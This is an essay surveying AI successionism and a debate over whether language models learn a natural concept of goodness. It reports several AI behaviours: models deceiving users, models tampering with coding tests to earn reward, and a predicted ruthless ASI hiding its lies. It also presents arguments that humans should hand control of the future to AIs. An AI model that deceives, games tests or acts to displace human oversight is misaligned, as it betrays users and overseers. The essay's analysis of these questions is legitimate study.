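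In a million years, the galaxy could be home to far more minds than all the people who have ever lived, each wiser and happier than anyone alive today, with arts and friendships of kinds we couldn't follow. None of them would be human or care about anything humans cared about. The earlier table lists such a future as only "perhaps" containing something worthwhile. Successionists would change that to "Yes", and many would add that it could be better than any future people would run for themselves. They can point out that people once cared only about their own tribe, and that those who extended their concern to outsiders now look right. Caring only about our own species may be one more prejudice.

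Someone might accept only part of this view. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes control successionism, the view that humans should no longer steer the future, from experiential successionism, the view that the universe could do without humans or any other organic life because AIs would have the feelings instead. A person who wants wise machines to govern a world of contented people accepts only the first. The essay accepts a mild version of control successionism, since incorruptible AIs might make new kinds of government possible, but it objects to the idea that humans should have no say in their future.

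### Children, evolution and greater minds

The robotics pioneer Hans Moravec thought of future machines as our children, and called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical essay in Truthdig, quotes his claim that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that will take over. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes a passage in which Moravec says he is less alarmed than many because the machines will be "ourselves in more potent form".

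Richard Sutton also compares AI to a child when arguing against people who want to keep it under control. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

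Parents can let go of their children partly because they know roughly what their children are like, since a child is born with a human nature and then spends years in the household. Paul Christiano made this objection to comparing AIs with children in a 2018 essay, *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*. He thought it just as accurate to compare AIs with the companies we create. Optimists picture our automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art, but we could equally picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and making its own strange kind of profit.

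Achievements also have no special role in the comparison between AIs and children. Parents leave the house to their own child even if a stranger is more capable. If AIs are our children, they may inherit the world whether or not they achieve anything remarkable.

Tim Tyler, who argued with Yudkowsky online for years, expected evolution to keep producing valuable things after machines had replaced humans. He reasoned that natural selection had produced everything anyone has ever valued, including love and music, and that nobody had to protect these while they were evolving. He therefore saw little reason to restrict evolution to the values one species holds at one time.

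Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, bases the argument on thermodynamics. He holds that matter tends to form arrangements that capture and use up more energy, and that people should help this along. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). But arrangements that capture and use up more energy may not be good, since bush fires also do this. And if physics guaranteed the outcome, there would be little need for a movement to promote it.

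Tyler's version is harder to dismiss, because unguided evolution did produce humans. But evolution worked through animals with feelings, and Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence may not need feelings. The evidence also comes from a single planet, where evolution produced tapeworms as well as people who compose string quartets, so what comes next might or might not be valuable.

The remaining argument is that greater minds may have greater worth. Most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's because humans have richer experience, longer plans and deeper attachments. A mind with far more of these should then matter more than we do. Kulveit quotes Daniel Faggella, the best-known advocate of this argument, imagining a being "that is above man as man is above rodents". Google co-founder Larry Page seems to have held a similar view. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats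 the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of a 2015 birthday party for Musk, at which Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

However, people who rank humans above mice don't usually rank a brilliant physicist above a postman. They treat everyone past a certain level of ability as equal in worth. If they are right, a superintelligence could be our equal and have no better claim to the planet than we do. Even if it were worth more, it wouldn't follow that it may replace us, just as a family that is morally better than yours has no right to take your house.

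These grounds would justify different futures. Suppose unfeeling probes, descended from machines we built, outcompete everything else and fill the galaxy. They are our offspring in Moravec's sense, and evolution has selected them, but Faggella would consider this a disaster.

### The worthy successor

Faggella runs an AI market-research business and a podcast, *The Trajectory*, about which minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", as he puts it in his notes. He describes a worthy successor as an entity more capable and intelligent than all of humanity and better able to survive. He thinks greater moral value follows from these qualities. In his view, the successor should be so impressive that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future path of life.

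He thinks two qualities matter most in a worthy successor. It must be conscious, so that its life can go well for it. It must also keep expanding what he calls potentia, a word he takes from Spinoza for all the powers that help living things survive, such as shells and language.

*Alignment and succession* argues that Faggella invented this use of "potentia" because every ordinary term, such as "complexity", has absurd implications when maximised. A reader replied that this was unfair, since they understood potentia to mean life becoming richer in a way that respects individuals. On this reading, Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming that AIs must take over. The two readings are incompatible, and which one is right matters a great deal to anyone who would live under the successor.

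Faggella's guests also disagree on the criteria. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone, and his condition for giving way is in the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Weaver Weinbaum, an independent researcher, wants a successor that expands the range of possible goals instead of pursuing fixed ones. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that a fluent chatbot can talk convincingly about consciousness without being conscious. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, suspects that the concepts of goodness and suffering may not apply beyond the present human context, which would leave no way to say whether a successor is worthy.

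In September 2025, Faggella held a symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended for Vox on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. She found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should be a tool that lets people flourish, Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that.

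Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries for now, and called it perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry it much further, and have blissful experiences that we could never dream of, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, though only a select group of humans would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said that AIs have learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on. But human writing could survive without human wishes still governing anything.

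The symposium shows that some people close to AI development take the view seriously, though an invitation-only event can't show how many do. It also shows that successionists' arguments differ on whether the successor must be conscious. Faggella's argument is about carrying consciousness further, so it would fail if the successor had none, while the researcher's argument would apply to any machine that had read enough, conscious or not.

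A purer version of the view would value achievements whether or not anyone experienced them. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended something similar in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one exceedingly beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. He later abandoned the idea. *Alignment and succession* argues against it using the example of mathematics, which many successionists love. A person who feels the beauty of a proof has evidence that the experience of looking at it is valuable, but it doesn't follow that proofs would be valuable in a universe with nobody to understand them.

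### Fifty thousand years of change

People who lived 50,000 years ago would probably find some of our values baffling and others wicked. We leave small children with paid strangers all day, and many of us think a foreigner's life matters as much as a cousin's. Nobody planned these changes, and few of us would undo them. Successionists infer that a future whose values are just as far from ours need not be worse, and that its inhabitants won't regret the change either. One reader of *Alignment and succession* expects the humans of 10,000 years from now to be no closer to the reader's present values than a civilisation of AIs would be, feels no more attached to them, and considers neither group "us".

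We judge a change in values by the values it gave us, so we are nearly as likely to approve of a bad change as a good one. Our approval is therefore very weak evidence that the change was good. If slavery had spread everywhere and come to seem natural, people would look back on its few opponents as cranks and be glad to have outgrown them. *Alignment and succession* makes a similar point about drugs. Someone given enough fentanyl may keep choosing it, but this doesn't show that their life has improved.

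We could learn more from people who lived before the change, if we could tell them the facts and give them time to think. A mother who had buried half her children would readily agree that vaccines were an improvement. She might be horrified that many old people now live and die among strangers, and she wouldn't obviously be wrong. Her verdict would probably be mixed, but at least the change wouldn't have shaped it.

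Groups that left almost no descendants are even less able to give their view of what followed. Neanderthals still lived in Europe fifty thousand years ago. They made tools and cared for their injured, but little remains of them now except a small share of living people's DNA. We may be content with how things turned out, but we can't infer from this whether they would have been. If AIs replaced humanity, an observer likewise couldn't tell from the AIs' satisfaction whether humans had lost anything.

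We also don't know how far human values have moved. About 50,000 years ago, people on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi were painting animals on cave walls. They presumably also loved their children, mourned the dead and laughed at one another. If our values are mostly theirs with different customs, the past shows only that modest changes are harmless, which is little reassurance about minds with nothing in common with ours. If our values are alien to theirs, the change was large enough to compare with a shift to a successor's values, but we can no longer assume that it was harmless.

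The argument does work against anyone who thinks that every unguided change ruins almost everything. Hanson made this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the reply, discussed earlier, was that a shared human brain may have held our values together. Samuel, who rejects successionism, accepts in Vox that we can't expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years, and criticises humanists for treating "human" as a fixed category.

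People may disagree mainly about how fast change should go and who should consent to it. A reader of the LessWrong post *There are two moral worldviews* suggests that each of us has a "comfortable speed" of change. This would affect how much risk we let pioneers take on everyone's behalf, how much agreement we require before choosing between genetic changes, uploading and AI, and how tightly we try to bind later generations. Over the last 50,000 years, people changed slowly enough for each generation to raise the next, which a singularity might not allow.

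Nina Panickssery objects that the argument confuses change within a family with the replacement of one family by another. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she says she would rather have our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if they spread more slowly and produced less total value by some objective measure. She also wouldn't want her relatives replaced by kinder, happier strangers. Her critics reply that if she is glad apes evolved into humans, she should also be glad of an accurate simulation that ran a similar process much faster. She thinks that might be acceptable if the simulation contained every intermediate life in full, because she values her children for themselves and not only as the source of her grandchildren. But nobody builds AI that way. She also agrees that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to leave a worthy successor behind.

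### Who wants happy aliens?

Samuel's main reply to the successionists at the symposium was that value is always value to someone. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Andrés Vaccari raised a related doubt about an older argument, that we should become posthuman because posthumanity would be better than present humanity. He called this the Posthuman Beneficence Argument and held that it gives the only reason for becoming posthuman that could be morally compelling, but he questioned whether it succeeds. One difficulty is what "better" means, since people can only judge in advance by present standards.

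Futurism argues that successionists contradict themselves by calling humanity expendable while assuming that conscious beings have an important place in the universe. The two claims are consistent if consciousness is what matters and humans are one of several kinds of being that could have it. But the objection does show that successionists still judge a successor by some of their own values, since they want it to be conscious, and usually happy, curious and creative too.

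In a 2023 reply, *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free*, Nate Soares agrees with Yudkowsky that a future full of strange, happy minds would be a good outcome, but he expects AI to prevent it. He argues that people came to want all kinds of creatures to flourish because of their particular history, which included living in groups and learning to sympathise with outsiders, and that an AI with a different history may not come to want this. An AI without that wish would have no reason to create happy aliens or to spare the ones it met.

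If Soares is right, successionists need much of what alignment researchers need, because making a machine very capable won't be enough to make it a worthy successor. Someone has to know how to make a machine conscious and glad to be alive, and how to keep it that way as it improves itself. Faggella's criteria are therefore an alignment target, although one with fewer requirements than most people would choose.

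A successionist can answer that an AI doesn't have to value happy aliens if it is itself a happy alien. That brings back the question of whether worthwhile lives appear when nobody sets out to create them, and Christiano tried to estimate the answer.

He pointed out that a universe full of AIs pursuing their own goals could be good in two ways. They might want what we want, or they might flourish on their own terms while we were happy for them despite our differences. He called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the condition is:

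*value of the successor's future ≥ 0.9 × value of an aligned AI's future*

An unaligned AI would need 90 points to meet this high bar, on a scale where an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction is worth none. Christiano guessed that flourishing of this kind would recover about a quarter of the value lost by building an unaligned AI, making it worth 25 points on average. He was very unsure, and thought that more reflection could move his estimate down to nothing or up past 90%. Some unaligned AIs might pass easily and others fail completely, so he considered it an important moral question which ones we should be happy about.

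He also wanted to try alignment first because people with an aligned AI could go on thinking about what makes life worth living and still decide later to hand over to somebody else, whereas people who hand over first can't take the decision back. Kulveit argues similarly that humans are nowhere near as wise as they could become, individually or together, and that a handover chosen by a much wiser humanity would be different from one that competition forced on us now. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then behaving as if they had shown that the succession we are likely to get is good.

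Waiting has risks too. A reader of *Alignment and succession* who also wants a long period of reflection asks what would happen if, during that period, human control caused enormous suffering among AIs, or people drifted into a totalitarian state and got stuck there. These risks are a serious argument for treating AIs well and perhaps for sharing power with them, but they are not nearly enough to justify leaving AIs everything.

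### Staying recognisably human

Soares would welcome aliens if they were happy, but the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants the future to contain people we would recognise. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he treats humanness as morally valuable apart from happiness. He cites *Brave New World*, whose drugged citizens are extremely happy but have lost human relationships. He also describes the plaster casts at Pompeii, which show mothers sheltering their children, and the graffiti and election posters that make those deaths feel close to us.

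Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare Test" to check whether a future civilisation still contains some of what Shakespeare wrote about and whether its members could still appreciate his plays. He applies it to three paths that he considers horrible. On the first, parents who edit their children's genes to favour athleticism and intelligence over empathy might produce gorgeous sociopaths, who would see Shakespeare as one more Neanderthal. On the second, brains connected closely enough might merge into a single mind, reducing billions of streams of consciousness to one. Surgeons seem able to do the reverse, dividing one stream into two by cutting the link between the hemispheres. On the third, AIs take over and nobody is conscious.

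Hoel's fear about AI rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man in a room holds a conversation in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. Hoel reports that fewer than 18% of philosophers in a 2020 survey thought that the room understands Chinese. He concludes that machines could be extremely intelligent and feel nothing. Such a machine might praise Shakespeare, but it would appreciate him no more than a wall spray-painted with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE!" does. A civilisation of such machines could therefore seem to pass the test by staging *Hamlet* every night.

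The majority of philosophers could be wrong about this, and the survey asked only about a man with a rule book, not about every possible machine. But Hoel's warning applies fully to Faggella, because he requires the successor to be conscious. If nobody can tell whether it is, a mistake could put out the flame he wants to spread.

The case for humanness itself is weaker. Hoel says that our ethics doesn't apply to truly inhuman societies, any more than it applies to lions, so we can say nothing interesting about whether they are good. But if so, we can't call them horrible either. He can fairly say that nobody has grounds for calling them better, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace us because they think such a society would be better. The Shakespeare Test is also oddly strict about culture. The painters of Sulawesi would have understood little of *Measure for Measure*, with its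 nuns and magistrates, though they might have followed the jealousy in *Othello*.

*Alignment and succession* defends ordinary human attachments with a parable. A man enjoying a forest meets a Forest Successionist, who offers plastic plants and drones that will be greener and birdier than the real thing. Whenever he names something he likes, such as the smell or the rustling, the Successionist promises a plastic version with more of it. The man can't list everything he loves about the forest, so he can't show what the replacement would leave out.

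Some readers sided with the Forest Successionist. One pointed out that loggers have already cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on America's west coast. Instead of a plastic forest, this reader imagined a better one, with enormous trees that grow their own handholds, streams full of life, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The reader would be elated to have such a forest somewhere, but not everywhere, because variety is valuable too. This is a good answer to people who resist all improvement. But the improved forest is still recognisably a forest and is better by the standards of people who love forests, so a human value guided every change.

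The essay also argues that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that they are the best possible use of their atoms. One reader replied that an AI could claim the same right and take the universe for itself, and that a successor could displace people gradually without violating anyone's property rights. So the principle permits people to resist replacement but doesn't establish who should prevail.

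### Why the view spreads

Kulveit asks why people might come to believe successionism, whether or not it is true. He thinks that ideas often spread because they relieve an uncomfortable conflict between other beliefs, and that people who build AI have several such conflicts. They want to see themselves as good but know the arguments that their work may be catastrophic. They have learned to trust progress, and they would like to be on the winning side of history. Expecting machines to outdo everything they are proud of also makes them sad. Successionism removes all this discomfort at once, because builders who believe it can expect a good future and see their part in building it as heroic.

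Kulveit expects people to keep combining existing ideas until some version of this view catches on. Environmentalists have made people feel guilty about what our species has done to others, campaigns against racism have taught them to distrust anyone who favors their own kind, and believers in historical destiny have long claimed that resistance is useless. AIs may help spread the view, since a chatbot that persuades users it deserves moral concern gets more of their time and money. Some GPT-4o personas have already led people to become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. Kulveit warns that later models will be more persuasive, whether or not they are any better at ethics.

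Kulveit's account explains why a clever person might believe successionism without good reasons, but it doesn't show that successionists lack good reasons. One reader complained that Kulveit had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who fear AI, since they also get to see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of doom and had notes for an essay on it. His account is most useful to someone already drawn to successionism, as a reason to check whether the arguments would still seem good if they weren't so comforting.

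People can also reach this position through resignation. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a builder at a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule us permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He said this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he could see no other and feared extinction more. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) calls support for giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control "handoverism", and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it. That estimate is one observer's impression, and it includes people who expect the AI to look after humans, so it doesn't show how many would accept our disappearance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected handoverism in late November 2026, though Williams doubts his sincerity.

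Opponents of successionism are just as hard to count. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many technologists who reject the label still want posthumans to take over from our biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of the technologists themselves, perhaps as uploads, rather than separate machines.

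## The view that it depends on how the minds are made

Technologists who would leave the future to uploads of themselves, but not to other machines, assume that a mind's origin affects what it values. They may be right. Even if capability and human values are separable in principle, as the orthogonality thesis holds, they could still occur together when people build minds in one way but not in another. An observer could then infer little about a brilliant civilisation's values from its knowledge of physics, but might infer a lot from how its minds acquired that knowledge.

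### Three routes to a capable mind

AlphaZero learned its games from the rules alone, without examples of human play. It played against itself and received a reward for winning, which gradually made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. This method, called reinforcement learning, can be very fast. MIRI cites a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and after three days played far better than any human. Neither program needed any information about people. If engineers could train a mind in the same way to win at business or war, it might have no concern for people either.

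A language model learns first from human writing. To guess how a letter of apology ends, it has to pick up something about guilt, friendship and what people expect of each other. Developers then use rewards to train it to answer questions, refuse some requests and finish long tasks. Heylighen relied on this when he argued that such models get their values from the same source as their knowledge, which is human writing.

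An upload would begin as a particular person, with that person's concepts and motives, including whatever in the brain makes other people's pain hard to watch. Nobody has made one yet, but in theory this route starts closest to human values, though it also starts with human vanity and greed. A contributor to the discussion in *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* takes the history of autocracy as evidence that giving a human-like mind far more power than anyone else has almost always ends badly. The contributor fears the same outcome from superintelligent language models, which could be as deceitful and power-hungry as the people they learned from.

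| Route | Where the mind's values come from | What could separate them from ours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from nothing | The score its designers chose | Probably nothing joined them to begin with |
| Human writing, then rewards | What people wrote down, and what developers reward | Rewards that outweigh the writing |
| Uploading | The person who was copied | Power, editing, and competition between copies |

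Training an AI on human examples doesn't give it human values unless the examples contain those values. Unlike AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from millions of positions in human games. It learned to play Go from those games, but records of Go moves contain almost nothing about how to treat people.

Language models now dominate AI, but self-play has well-funded supporters. David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, backed the company to build a system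 that discovers knowledge "from its own experience, rather than ours". According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Ineffable has not yet published a paper, a demonstration or a benchmark result, so outsiders can't tell how well the method will work. If it succeeds, a superintelligence could be built without the training on human writing that makes some people hopeful about language models.

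### What changed Dalrymple's mind

Dalrymple is one of those people. He directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and knows the arguments for catastrophe well. He divides his beliefs into three periods, 1999–2012, 2016–2023 and 2025–2026.

He described the earliest in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with an AI safety teacher who writes as Vals. In 2012 he wasn't worried about AI, because he expected capable minds to be drawn towards valuing something like "sophistication". He even thought we would be better off with superintelligences that pursued this than with ones that pursued what people call human values. He later retracted the comments where he wrote this, but is now tempted to restore them.

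AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol ended that period. Dalrymple realised that a system could develop dangerous strategic skill without any wisdom, or any sense of what matters beyond one narrow goal, and the paperclip maker began to seem more coherent to him. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and was no wiser, hadn't already convinced him, but it relied on human programmers to tell it what made a position good, whereas AlphaGo had largely learned this for itself. Once a program has learned strategy so well in one game, it is easier to imagine one that learns it in every domain.

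Language models prompted his most recent change of view. He thinks that between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, the best models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He told Alfour that what he has seen is far more likely if his beliefs from 1999–2012 were right than if those from 2016–2023 were. He still regards AlphaZero as a compelling example of a cold, amoral optimiser, so he hasn't simply returned to his earlier beliefs. He now also claims that learning human concepts, including moral ones, is the most efficient route to strategic ability.

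Anyone can replay the games that changed his mind in 2016. The evidence that later changed it again is much harder to share, because most of it comes from his own conversations with the models. At the end of 2024, he was still advising people against such conversations.

### A concept that other minds would find

Dalrymple says the models have grasped the natural abstraction of Good. He takes the term "natural abstraction" from the AI researcher John Wentworth, who uses it for concepts that very different minds would form because of how the world is organised. Dalrymple compares Good to calculus. Working out integrals takes many apparently unrelated tricks, but one simple idea underlies them, and he expects aliens would have that idea and mostly the same tricks.

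He describes the Good as how to behave among many agents who want different things. It includes being a helpful assistant, but the two sometimes conflict, for example when the user is wrong. He expects independent minds to agree on compassion, relieving suffering and not coercing others, but not on the cosmic value of offering incense. He doesn't even expect them to agree on "one human, one vote", since it may be hard to say what counts as one individual.

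His explanation of why all minds should find the same concept is much stranger. He believes that every mathematically consistent universe exists and that minds in some of them simulate others. These minds can't talk to each other, but each can work out what the rest are likely to choose, just as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. He thinks they would form a coalition that favours certain ways of living, and that the ways favoured by the largest coalition are the ethical ones. Since nobody can invade another universe, the arrangement has to benefit everyone who joins. A reader of the dialogue with Vals called the theory "only a promissory note" and asked whether such a coalition would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

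Someone can reject all of this and still think that language models have learned a usable idea of decency from us. The metaphysics matters later, when the models have gone far beyond human writing. Something would then have to keep them close to the same concept, and if the coalition doesn't exist, it is unclear what would.

Dalrymple does not want people to remain in charge either. He calls keeping recognisably human systems in control of the future an "anti-goal", and he wants AI to start from human culture without being "shackled" to it. He also expects that people who reflected for long enough would agree with him. If he is right, human values, in the sense that includes what people would want on reflection, would survive even with no human giving orders. If he is wrong about what people would conclude, his plan is a considerate version of successionism.

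Dalrymple's claim about present models is more modest than it sounds, because he distinguishes between learning the concept of good, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone tries to make the model do otherwise. A student who understands differentiation can still get an exam question wrong, but makes different mistakes from a student who never understood it and improves faster with practice. Dalrymple thinks the models are like the student who understands. A commenter on the dialogue with Alfour worried that a model "may know what good means but not care", the same gap between knowing and caring that was a problem for the Kantian argument. The student analogy doesn't address this worry, because it assumes the student wants to pass.

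### How much information goodness takes

MIRI's researchers think that very few of the possible starting points for an AI lead anywhere good. Dalrymple agrees, in a sense, but thinks that language models begin at one of them. He pictures the good starting points as a basin, like the land from which all the rain runs down into one lake. A system in the basin may still be a long way from the lake. His argument can be set out in steps:

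1. An AI will improve towards the Good only if it starts in the basin, and specifying a start there takes a great deal of information, perhaps gigabits.
2. Human writing contains enough of this information, although it also contains a lot of rubbish.
3. A model that learns to predict human writing arrives at a fairly good explanation of what it means to be good before anyone has rewarded it for anything.
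4. Such a model can pick out the wiser parts of what it has read, write better material and help to train a successor, which then does the same.
5. Therefore, further self-improvement will probably move language models towards the Good.

A gigabit is a billion yes-or-no choices, about as much information as the plain text of two hundred novels. The chance of getting them all right by tossing coins is one in a number with about 300 million digits. Nobody could write out a reward that precise by hand, which is why Dalrymple thinks reaching the basin by reinforcement learning from scratch would be almost impossibly hard. The result of a game of Go supplies at most one bit of information, and only about Go. So he can hold that the basin is tiny for AlphaZero's descendants but broad for Claude's.

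His figure is a guess. The entire human genome holds about six gigabits, and most of that has nothing to do with kindness. If decency takes gigabits, people must get most of it from one another after birth, which fits his emphasis on culture. But if decency comes mostly from inherited instincts, the figure is too high, and people may never have needed to write down some of the missing information.

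The fourth step is the weakest. Text with enough information to describe a good person can also describe a dishonest one, so something has to choose between them. Dalrymple accepts this and thinks the choice needs direction from outside, ideally in plain language, through a document such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. An AI then judges other AIs' outputs by those principles and assigns the rewards, and its own training improves along with theirs. He believes this finds the Good faster than a process with humans in the loop. But a judge with slightly wrong values will prefer outputs that fit them, and its successors may inherit the error and doubt it less. Further reflection may only make them apply the wrong values more consistently. Dalrymple would answer that reflection will find the Good because it is the most coherent explanation of what people have written about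 morality, but his critics dispute this claim.

As evidence, he compares OpenAI's o3 with Opus 4.5. The training of o3 relied more on human management and on rewards for answers that a computer can check, while the training of Opus 4.5 relied more on an AI judge. Of the two, o3 seems to him further from being reliably good. This is what we would expect if his argument were right, but models from different companies also differ in their data, their written principles and much else, and he is judging the models himself.

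In the dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple puts the remaining risk of catastrophe at 5 to 8%. He calls that unacceptable, though it is far below the figures of over 90% from MIRI's research leaders, but he wants AI to improve itself faster. He thinks a pause would have been better in 2023, but that openly available models are now close to being dangerous in the hands of hackers and makers of biological weapons, and that only good superintelligences can build the defences in time. Those defences would include rewriting all critical software with proofs that it is correct. Vals asks whether it is wise to trust such impressions over a pause, which almost anyone would agree reduces the risk from AI. Dalrymple's answer depends on his judgement that other people will build the dangerous systems anyway.

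### Why Alfour is not convinced

Alfour mainly objects that there is no single concept of goodness for the models to find. Many different policies lead to good results in different circumstances, and he sees nothing that would unify them. He thinks the models are even more confused than people about which policies work, since they give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on how somebody asks. A commenter reports that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek moralised more about drug use in Russian than in other languages. That looks more like several cultures' opinions than a single concept of goodness.

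Dalrymple can reply that a student who understands something may still give different answers on different days. But Alfour also has an explanation for why the models seem good. He argues that a model can learn what we think is good more easily than what is actually good, and that as models get better at this, their failures become harder for us to notice. A model could then seem wiser every year while repeating our mistakes about what is good.

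He doesn't think a good individual would be enough, either. He thinks most of what people have learned about goodness lies in how they have built their societies. He believes most people would be terrible rulers if they had enormous power, and he expects the same of Claude, or of a million Claudes. Dalrymple agrees that one all-powerful AI would be bad, but doesn't expect one, since there are already millions of copies of Claude and none has much advantage over the rest. This makes him less worried about tyranny than Bostrom is, but his view is open to the argument that competition between many agents can gradually weaken the values of all of them.

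The sharpest disagreement is over the evidence. Dalrymple thinks that question-and-answer tests can't detect the Good at all, and that Anthropic's misalignment scores track it unreliably. He says that someone with more than a thousand hours' experience of language models, such as himself, can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour replies that this experience is the problem, because anyone who spends that long with a person, a group or a machine picks up its associations and tastes and starts to imagine its reactions. He adds that people who get nothing intelligible out of the models stop using them, so the experts are also the people whom the models suit best.

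Alfour's argument is stronger here. A model with good values will probably be thoughtful, warm and perceptive in conversation, and so will a model that has learned what thoughtful people enjoy. If both are about equally likely to impress Dalrymple in a two-hour conversation, then however impressed he is, he has very little evidence about which one he has met. Alfour would give more weight to evidence from somebody who placed models in many real moral situations and recorded how they acted.

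Dalrymple openly acknowledges this weakness. He says his earlier self would have been very suspicious of anyone who adopted his view after talking to language models, and that he would have avoided the models if he had cared only about keeping his own judgement sound. He also wants some people to remain uninfluenced by AI so they can help decide whether its idea of goodness deserves approval.

He also concedes to Alfour in their dialogue that models often try to deceive their users, and adds in the comments that he still meets subtle deceptions from them every day. He blames instructions that treat the model as an adversary, and especially reinforcement learning in which a less intelligent system controls the rewards of a more intelligent one. He believes the models have a much more truthful underlying tendency that would come to dominate if they could improve themselves freely.

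That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because a model's honesty counts as its real character and its lies count as damage. Alfour offers a way to tell. If a model stops lying after you object to a couple of its lies, it has probably understood what is wrong with lying. If its lies become subtler until you no longer find any, you may only have reached the limit of what you can detect.

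### What each of them expects to see

Dalrymple predicts that confusion about what morality is, and about the classic moral dilemmas, will have mostly cleared up by 2032, although the answers will take longer to spread. He expects this to include an understanding of how to keep behaviour moral without guilt or retribution. He also expects that within a few years some language models will be widely recognised as safe and effective for treating mental health problems.

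Alfour says that if goodness were like calculus, there would already be a standard definition of morality, a known set of tools and whole classes of solved moral problems. He would count it as progress if people solved coordination problems reliably, worked out how to raise and educate children well, or settled questions such as abortion and euthanasia in a way that became common knowledge. He sees the opposite trend, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to widespread cynicism about morals.

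Dalrymple replies that physicists still can't reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and nobody concludes from this that there are no laws of physics. People could also find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined the integral. So our slow progress is only weak evidence against a natural concept of goodness.

Most of these predictions are about moral theory, which people don't need in order to be good. Many who couldn't define morality are kind to their neighbours. A machine could also settle the debate over euthanasia and still cheat on its tasks. Agreement by 2032 also wouldn't necessarily show that the answers were right. If billions of people get their moral advice from a few similar chatbots, they may come to agree even if the chatbots are wrong. Alfour anticipates this problem when he insists that the solutions must not become common knowledge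 through "mass LLM psychosis".

Dalrymple's explanation of the lies implies a more useful prediction. If training by reward causes them, models that get less of this training, or whose rewards come from a wiser judge, should deceive people less even as they become more capable. If they deceive people just as much, the lies have a more fundamental cause.

### Whether more reward would weaken the link

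Dalrymple is wary of how language models are trained to program. Developers reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, and the model can sometimes earn the reward by tampering with the tests. He thinks this brings out a cheating personality and leads the model to associate coding in general with amorality. He would like Claude to have less reinforcement learning of this kind and a better constitution.

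Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the damage will be much worse in more powerful systems. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that, in practice, an AI can do impressive things only by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless, or by searching for whatever actions bring about a result. Such a search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because a lie that nobody discovers doesn't get in the way of the result. Byrnes believes language models have been fairly decent so far because most of their ability came from imitation.

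To show why this might not last, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years and opening it to find that they have built new sciences, as people did after the Stone Age. He argues that the models would have had to choose which new ideas to keep by whether the ideas worked, and that over the centuries this test would dilute the influence of human writing until hardly any was left. In Dalrymple's terms, the models would start in the basin but leave it as a result of their own success.

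A commenter objects that people passed the same test without all becoming ruthless. They invented writing, farming and physics because these things worked. If a model could imitate how people discover things, as well as what they have discovered, it might also keep something like their social instincts.

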